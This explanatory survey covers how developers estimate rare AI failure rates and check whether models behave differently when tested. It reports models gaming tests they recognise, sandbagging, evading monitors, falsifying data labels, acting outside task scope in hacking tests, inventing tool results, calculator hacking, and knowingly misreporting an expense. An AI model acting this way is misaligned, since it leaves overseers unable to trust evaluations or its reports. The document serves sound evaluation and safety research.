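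The team also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as resisting shutdown under different standing instructions. The forecasts were off by only five percentage points on average, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not predict how it would behave as an agent.

The method has several weaknesses. It relies on ten data points, so one unusual query can change the forecast. The largest set of queries was at most a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt.

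*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a follow-up from May 2026, identifies two assumptions that the forecasts depend on. The line must stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of task that will be riskiest in use. If a dangerous kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release, the forecast can be far too low. For the coding agent, a job in which a password expires at hour 30 could be such a task.

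The developer also cannot fit a line to its clean result, because each scenario has an observed failure rate of zero, and a rate of zero has no finite score. It would first have to measure very small probabilities, for example by replaying a session thousands of times from the moment the agent reads the password file.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

Several teams have since looked for ways to measure small probabilities with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by showing that checking one response per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but it complied at least once with 74 per cent when they sampled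 10,000 responses to each.

They then used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples they needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected harmful responses from the altered version and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, that response counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

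The team also found that harmless rewording could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Reworded variants are therefore not always near-copies, so the developer should measure *ρ* where possible instead of assuming it is high.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a problem close to the coding agent's. They trained a small model to compare secret tokens in a way that leaks no information through timing. The model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts either before or after the training, so the test could not show whether the training had helped.

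Their method compares the two versions of the model, reverses the change that training made, and continues past the earlier version until failures become common. In one example, this produced 124 failures in 1,024 attempts. It then uses the probabilities of those failing answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method can estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 graded attempts, but the tester needs both versions of the model and must already know which failure to look for.

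Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower probabilities, down to one in a billion, by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They did this only on two small models, and only for events they could verify independently, such as the appearance of particular words. They also warn that importance sampling in general may give an estimate that is far too low if the altered model finds only the easiest ways to fail and rarely produces the others.

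These three methods all require access to a model's weights or its full output probabilities, which a company that builds its agent on somebody else's model may not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does not need this access and includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in those two models it measures only excessively long output. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason at length first. An agent's 48-hour session contains thousands of decisions and responses from other systems, and small errors in the correction can multiply at every step. For now, the coding agent's developer could use these methods to study one decision, such as whether to log in with a password the agent has just read, but not to replace long test sessions.

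### What a test report should state

Developers often publish too little for anyone to make these calculations. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give a single figure without an interval, and they recommend calling that figure an "observed frequency" because "probability" suggests that it will hold outside the test. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for related trials.

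Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur notes that a reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced harm but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

At a minimum, a report should state the number of runs, the exposure, the dependence between runs and the resulting interval. The coding agent's developer could report its clean result as follows.

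| Item | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 sessions, no serious failures, with the definition of "serious" fixed before testing |
| Exposure | 2,000 hours, one copy at a time, nothing beyond the first hour |
| Dependence | 100 scenarios with 20 variants each; *ρ* assumed to be 0.5, since a clean result cannot provide an estimate |
| 95% upper limit for a one-hour session | 0.15% if all sessions were independent; 0.83% with the beta-binomial model, or 1.6% with the rough method |
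| 95% upper limit for a 48-hour session | None, unless the failure rate per hour is constant |

The developer should also decide before testing what failure rate it would accept. If it would accept at most one serious failure a day, it would need an upper limit of 0.01 per cent, which takes about 30,000 independent clean sessions of the length customers will use.

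## Checking whether a model behaves differently when it is tested

The upper limits in the developer's report hold only if the coding agent behaved in its test sessions as it will for customers. An agent that recognises a session as a test might leave the colleague's password alone during the test but use it in a real job. More sessions of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because the agent would recognise those too.

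Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) credit the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary interactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

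### Why a test can understate danger

A result can look too safe because the model recognised the test and behaved well, because the testers failed to draw out the model's ability, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Each cause affects tests of capability and tests of propensity differently.

| Cause | Effect on capability results | Effect on propensity results |
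|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low, because the prompts, tools or number of attempts were inadequate | The agent may look restrained because it never managed to misbehave |
| Sandbagging | Too low, because the model held back | The agent may look unable to cause a harm that it could cause, and the tendency to hide ability goes unrecorded |
| Good behaviour in recognised tests | Usually little changed, because the model still tries to succeed | The rate of bad behaviour is too low |

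Capability results matter because developers have used them to justify releases. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the argument that a model must be safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. A dangerous model that scores badly because of weak prompts or sandbagging would be judged safe under this argument.

A model might sandbag because people instruct it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces, according to the account of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A sandbagging model usually has to recognise the test first, so the causes can overlap, but they need different remedies. A tester whose prompts are poor has to improve them, but if an agent behaves well because it has noticed that the package server is fake,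 the tester has to make the scenario more realistic.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. AISI gave models pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked them to pick out the real one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time, Mythos 5 88 per cent and the older Opus 4.7 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. AISI notes that all the models did better than before because it had found prompts that elicit this ability better. A low score may therefore mean that the tester worded the question badly.

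A correct answer shows that a model can recognise a test when somebody raises the possibility. To find out whether it does so unprompted, testers usually have a judge model search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". In AISI's tests of whether Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8 per cent of ordinary runs. The figure was 2.8 per cent in runs where it had to continue from a record of sabotage already under way. AISI attributes these low rates mainly to new methods for making its test environments realistic.

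Other tests produce much higher rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research, an outside group, tested the model for deception and sabotage, it voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at its highest. The rate was 9.6 per cent when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the rate was 27.7 per cent at the second-highest setting.

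Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its other tests revealed little about Astra's real tendencies, because Astra's awareness of being tested was so high and Apollo had only three days for testing. In one simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo's conclusion seems right, because 10,000 runs are enough to measure a rare behaviour precisely but don't show what Astra does when it believes the work is real.

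The trend between models is less clear. Anthropic found significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, than in earlier models. A month later it found less in Opus 5 than in the comparison models, and could not explain why. For Opus 4.8, two measures of voiced awareness gave opposite results, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card. Testers should therefore compare rates only from the same test, judge and reasoning setting.

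OpenAI also counts a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. An agent can do this without concluding that the whole situation is artificial. For example, a coding agent might reason that a reviewer will check only whether the program runs, and neglect everything else. OpenAI calls this oversight gaming when the reasoning seems to lead to the behaviour and undermines what the test result means. It uses a judge model to identify these cases from the agent's reasoning, and acknowledges that this does not establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

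### Awareness that a model does not mention

A model may recognise a test and write nothing about it. To look for this, Heidari and colleagues built linear probes, which are simple measurements of a model's internal activity. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a request from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. At each layer of the model, they recorded the activity *a* at the end of the prompt and calculated the average difference:

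*v* = average of [*a*(real-use prompt) − *a*(test prompt)]

A new prompt's score is how far the model's activity on that prompt points in the direction of *v*. A low score means the model represents the prompt more like a test.

The researchers tried this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They compared prompts from real chatbot users with prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. In every model, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on some layers did worse than guessing, and choosing the best layer makes the result look stronger. Real and test prompts also differ in topic, style and length, although the matched pairs make it less likely that the probe was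 detecting only those differences.

Heidari and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 answers from each model for signs that the model was aware of being tested. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed none, and in nearly all the others the signs were weak or ambiguous. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was never stronger than 0.19, positive or negative, and for most of the models a randomly chosen probe direction would have done as well. A tester who read only the answers would have concluded that these models almost never distinguish tests from real use.

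Training seems to strengthen both signals. For Olmo3-32B, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, signs of awareness appeared in 0.9 per cent of answers at the first stage and 6.1 per cent at the last. The probe could already separate tests from real use at the first stage, and did so better after the model learned from example conversations. Developers may therefore produce some awareness without training for it.

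Anthropic found a more specific case in an early version of Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. The model was checking expenses, and its prompt didn't mention grading. When two rules applied to one receipt, the model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the phrases "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The model's final report counted the receipt twice without noting the overlap. Anthropic looked mainly at transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so this example doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

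More recent figures suggest that this may not be rare. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge looked for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

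The three figures for Opus 5 (95 per cent when asked, 9.8 per cent in its reasoning and 32 per cent in its internal activity) come from different tests, so the differences between them are not meaningful. But they show why a tester should not report a single "awareness rate". Written reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

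### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look less safe than it is, although testers mostly worry that it will look safer. OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test places an agent in a workplace task just after it has met a barrier, such as a message denying access. The agent passes if it respects the barrier and fails if it looks for a way round it.

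In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' results on this test with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' generated text mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Yet all six followed warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

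The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. The overall pass rate was 46.1 per cent, but it rose to 61.3 per cent when a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When a model thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it passed only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for an instruction it should ignore.

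Hsu and Arnesen matched the test runs to real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Their comparison also cannot prove that awareness caused the failures. For example, models may guess the purpose correctly in scenarios where the warning is clearer, and a clearer warning would be easier to respect whether or not they guessed. Still, a developer who assumed that awareness always improves behaviour would have corrected these results in the wrong direction.

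AISI is similarly uncertain about Astra, which, in simulated hacking tests, attacked open-source projects outside the scope of its task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes pointed out real errors in the simulation. It is therefore hard to infer from the tests how Astra would act on real systems, as it is with Anthropic's newer models. AISI has started further experiments to test whether the belief influences Astra's attacks. Such a belief can also be wrong, as it was for Mythos 5.

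### Changing awareness to see what it causes

Testers can check whether awareness of being tested causes a model to behave differently by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. One way is to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the people who had set it up. Other tests showed limited effects. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary that quotes these findings, notes that suppression reduced what the model wrote about tests but had much less effect on awareness it did not mention. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the system card for a later model, Mythos Preview, and describes a similar pattern, in which cooperation with misuse increased but deception and power-seeking changed little.

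This result may mean that these models are somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. But Anthropic points out that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how a model detects attempted misuse. If so, suppressing that check would remove a defence that the model also has in real use, and the experiment would exaggerate the danger.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can also damage the model in unrelated ways. Heidari and colleagues changed models' internal activity along their probe's direction and found that the models became more likely to mention a test, so the direction affects what they write. But large changes made some models produce empty answers. Testers should therefore also change a randomly chosen direction by the same amount. If the model misbehaves as often after the random change as it does after suppression, reduced awareness probably did not cause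 the misbehaviour.

Making a model aware that it is being tested is easier, because the tester only has to edit the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered the model a forbidden shortcut and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

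For Fable 5.1, knowing about the test seems to have made little difference. This fits Anthropic's replays of the PyPI attack, in which stronger evidence of a real target changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. For Fable 5.2, a tester whose scenario was as obviously a test as the added line made it would have measured about a fifth of the original rate. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The line could also work as a hint that the user cares about good conduct. A tester could check this by adding a line that asks for good conduct without mentioning a test.

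Such experiments are worth publishing even when they find no effect. cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for reporting how often awareness shaped a choice but giving little idea of whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Readers who know only the frequency, 43 per cent, cannot adjust the other safety results for the effect of awareness.

### Drawing out ability that a test missed

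Awareness experiments don't help when testers are unsure what the agent is able to do. To find out, they start with the prompts and tools that customers will use, then try better instructions, more reasoning time, more attempts and better supporting software. They may also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one to test whether Opus 5 could help with known biological and chemical weapons, because a refusal would look like a lack of ability.

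Ordinary prompting can miss much of what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored higher on hacking tasks with better supporting software than with basic software. That gap comes from one old model and one kind of task, so a developer can't use it as a standard correction. The developer has to measure the gap for its own agent by increasing the effort until the score stops rising.

If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, better prompts may not be enough to reveal its full ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with a contest between two teams. One team at AISI prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three odd but harmless habits. To show that it had the hidden ability, each sandbagging model had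 to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The second team, which did not know the passwords, had to identify the sandbagging models.

The second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly: it missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It showed them correct answers to questions like those in the test, and a single example was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance.

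Training on one example cannot teach a model a subject, so a large jump in its score afterwards suggests that it already had the ability. But the honest models sometimes improved too, perhaps because they had learned how to present an answer. Even when it used training, the team classified only two of the five correctly. A jump is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability it wasn't showing, but poor evidence that it was hiding the ability deliberately. The developer can use the higher score to make decisions about dangerous capabilities whether or not the hiding was deliberate.

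Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution, but they list several limitations. A model with a password lock may be easier to unlock than one that developed sandbagging on its own. Training on examples from other kinds of task did not work, so testers need correct answers for each kind they want to check. The contest cannot give a general detection rate because all the models came from the same original and only one team tried to detect the sandbagging.

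Testers also sometimes look for scores far enough below chance to suggest deliberate underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how psychologists use this method to detect people who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four possible answers, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 or less would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so a model that scores near chance may still be underperforming deliberately.

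Transcripts can also show signs of sandbagging. Anthropic had a model grade 850 transcripts from tests of Opus 5's dangerous capabilities for such signs, and it flagged 18 as even slightly concerning or strange. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to score more points but decided that using it would be cheating, so it had a good reason for scoring lower. Anthropic saw no general sign of sandbagging but calls the audit lightweight. Such audits may miss sandbagging, because when OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, Astra could evade monitors built to catch it. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags by choice, but it makes a clean set of transcripts weaker evidence that a model is not sandbagging.

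The coding agent's developer should first test the agent in the version of the password scenario where it has permission to log in. Suppose the agent succeeds in only 40 per cent of sessions. The developer could train a copy on a few successful logins from other scenarios and repeat the test. If the copy succeeds in 95 per cent of sessions, the agent probably had the ability all along, and many of the sessions in which it did not use the password are weaker evidence of restraint than they seemed. The developer should use the trained copy only to measure ability, because the training may also have changed how the copy tends to behave.

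### Comparing the coding agent's tests with real use

To find out how far it can rely on its 2,000 clean sessions, the developer needs some real sessions. It could let its own programmers use the agent for a few weeks under close monitoring, if they agree to have their sessions analysed. Then it could proceed as follows.

1. Match test sessions with real sessions in which the agent faced a similar problem, such as a missing permission. Comparing a blocked agent with one that is fixing a spelling mistake would mix up awareness and difficulty.
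2. Have the same judge model search the reasoning in both sets for mentions of a test, and have people check a sample of its verdicts, including sessions where it found nothing.
3. Record what the agent thought the test was for, since a wrong guess can change its behaviour as much as a right one.
4. Show the model pairs of test and real sessions and ask which is real. An accuracy well above 50 per cent means that it can tell them apart, even if it rarely writes about tests.
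5. Run the same scenarios with and without a line stating that the session is a test, and compare the agent's behaviour.

The last step needs a behaviour that the agent shows fairly often. If the agent has no serious failures with or without the line, the developer cannot tell whether the line had any effect. The developer could instead count how often the agent opens the file with the password or tries a command it has no permission to run.

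Suppose the judge finds mentions of a test in 800 of the 2,000 test sessions (40 per cent) but in only 15 of 300 matched real sessions (5 per cent), and the agent opens the password file much less often when told that it is in a test. The 800 sessions then provide little evidence about what the agent does when it thinks the work is real. The developer can leave them out and apply the rule of three to the remaining 1,200. It should also calculate the limit with a larger share of sessions left out, in case the agent recognised other tests without mentioning it.

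| Assumed share of sessions in which the agent recognised the test | Sessions that still count | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 40% | 1,200 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 70% | 600 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | None | Unknown |

These limits are calculated as if the sessions were independent and a customer's session lasted one hour, so the real limits would be higher. It is a bigger problem if most of the 800 discounted sessions come from the password scenarios, because the remaining 1,200 may then contain almost no evidence about passwords, even if the overall limit is low. The developer should count the remaining sessions separately for each threat model.

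When a threat model loses most of its sessions, the developer should redo the tests. The agent's reasoning often shows which details revealed the test. Infobae lists inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. For the coding agent, the clue might be a package server with only six packages, or a password in a file where no programmer would put one. After fixing such details, the developer should repeat the comparison with real sessions, including the question about pairs. If the agent has stopped mentioning tests but still picks out the real session 95 per cent of the time, it can still tell when it is being tested.

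If the model behaves the same with and without the added line, the developer can keep the results and publish the awareness rates beside them. The developer will have to repeat the comparison for its next model, because OpenAI has found that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

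## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour before release

Developers who struggle to make invented scenarios look real can start from real conversations instead. They take recent conversations between users and their current model, remove the model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Developers can use it to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use, then check the forecast after release.

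*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how the method performed on models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers all worked at OpenAI, and the study depends on conversations that only OpenAI can read.

### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
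2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Add anything important to the list, write instructions for a judge model for each kind of misbehaviour, and then stop changing them. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
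5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, the developer does not have to estimate separately how often each situation arises, as it would with a benchmark's failure rate. The method replaces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

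They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations from business accounts, the coding tool Codex and software that connects to the models directly, as well as any with attached files. The main results therefore describe ordinary use of ChatGPT.

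For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The first set every rate equal to the previous model's. The second used OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly and cover nine of the 20 categories. The team converted those test scores into forecast rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models.

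Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team registered three hypotheses: that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, that it would beat the difficult-prompt tests, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. After the release, it improved the replay software and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

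### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, the real rate of a comparable category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent), while the difficult-prompt tests got it right in seven (54 per cent).

A developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much, so the results for all 27 comparisons are a fairer guide. The simulation was right in 20 and the difficult-prompt tests in 16. Among the larger changes, the difficult-prompt tests made six errors. Three of these concerned extremism, where the tests recorded no failures by any model and so predicted no change. For the ten larger changes that did not concern extremism, the simulation was right in nine and the difficult-prompt tests in seven, but this is a small sample.

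The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. But a high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others. A forecast only has to get the common and rare ones in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation recalculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues published is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

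The individual forecasts give a better idea of the method's strengths and failures.

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
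| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For tool results, the real rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The last two forecasts would have misled the developer, because they predicted large falls and the real rates rose.

To test the first hypothesis, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If the forecast probability is *p* and the judge flags *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

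−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score is better. The team averaged the difference between the two forecasters' scores over the 20 categories. If neither forecaster is better, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, so the team calculated how often random signs would favour the simulation at least as much as the actual scores did. This happened 66 per cent of the time (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the simulation beats the assumption of no change. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, largely because of the last two rows of the table.

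Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to improve on. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the other 11. The method would help a developer most when a new model behaves very differently from the old one.

The simulation beat the difficult-prompt tests in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they made before release, neither the comparison with no change (p = 0.64) nor the comparison with the difficult-prompt tests (p = 0.13) was significant.

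### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

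Researchers found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The behaviour first appeared with that model, so tests built from earlier models' failures would not have covered it. The replay needed only ordinary requests that gave the new model an opportunity to do it. However, this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour.

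The forecast for calculator hacking was also the least accurate of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, at 21 times too low. A developer who had read it might reasonably have stopped worrying about the behaviour just before it became three times as common.

The third hypothesis held, since an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The limit of 3 in 100,000 depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which nobody has shown it does. A behaviour at that limit would occur about 20 times on average, so it would very probably reach ten. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but that limit would hold only if the audit could detect a single case.

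### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model for different things than the old one. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so differences larger than chance had to come from the replay. The total error is the product of two ratios:

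forecast ÷ real rate = (own replay ÷ real rate) × (forecast ÷ own replay)

"Own replay" is the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.4 conversations. The forecast comes from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2 conversations. The first ratio measures the replay's error, and the second measures the effect of using older conversations.

The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that it generated replies with different software from the product's, and has since addressed this. That is encouraging because a developer can control its software, unlike what users do next. Errors from the replay and from changes in user behaviour can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the replay was realistic.

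The forecast still depends on which conversations are replayed. The rate for a typical category varied more from week to week for one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations to reduce the resulting forecast error.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the median forecast across the releases is wrong by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size is tolerable for many decisions, but occasionally a forecast is wrong by much more, and the developer cannot tell in advance which one.

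### Whether the model recognises a replay

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, replays and several kinds of ordinary test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classed the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
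| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The reasoning considered grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy that classified the transcripts relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

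Replays of coding tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, were less convincing. OpenAI found that the rate of voiced awareness was 9.6 per cent in the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original tasks. Different models had produced the original work, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real transcript from a pair. Sol chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. But Astra may notice differences that Sol misses.

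### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than replaying a chat, which may require only the conversation. The agent may run hundreds of commands in one turn, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. The developer also cannot safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is supposed to forecast.

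Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. They gave this simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent ran the same command as the original agent, the simulator could return the same result. It could also run commands on the copy of the code.

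They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.5 to replay work that GPT-5.4 had done. A judge model tried to pick the real session from each pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without the additional materials and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The team had improved the simulator and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might find clues that this one missed.

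The original transcript helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which seriously limits how well replay can detect emergent risky behaviour. If the old agent stopped at a locked package server and the new one tries to break in, the transcript doesn't show what would have happened, so the simulator has to make it up.

OpenAI has since used the method for several releases. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that two months later, OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the replay software too much. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old measurement method working until after release, even if it has built a better one.

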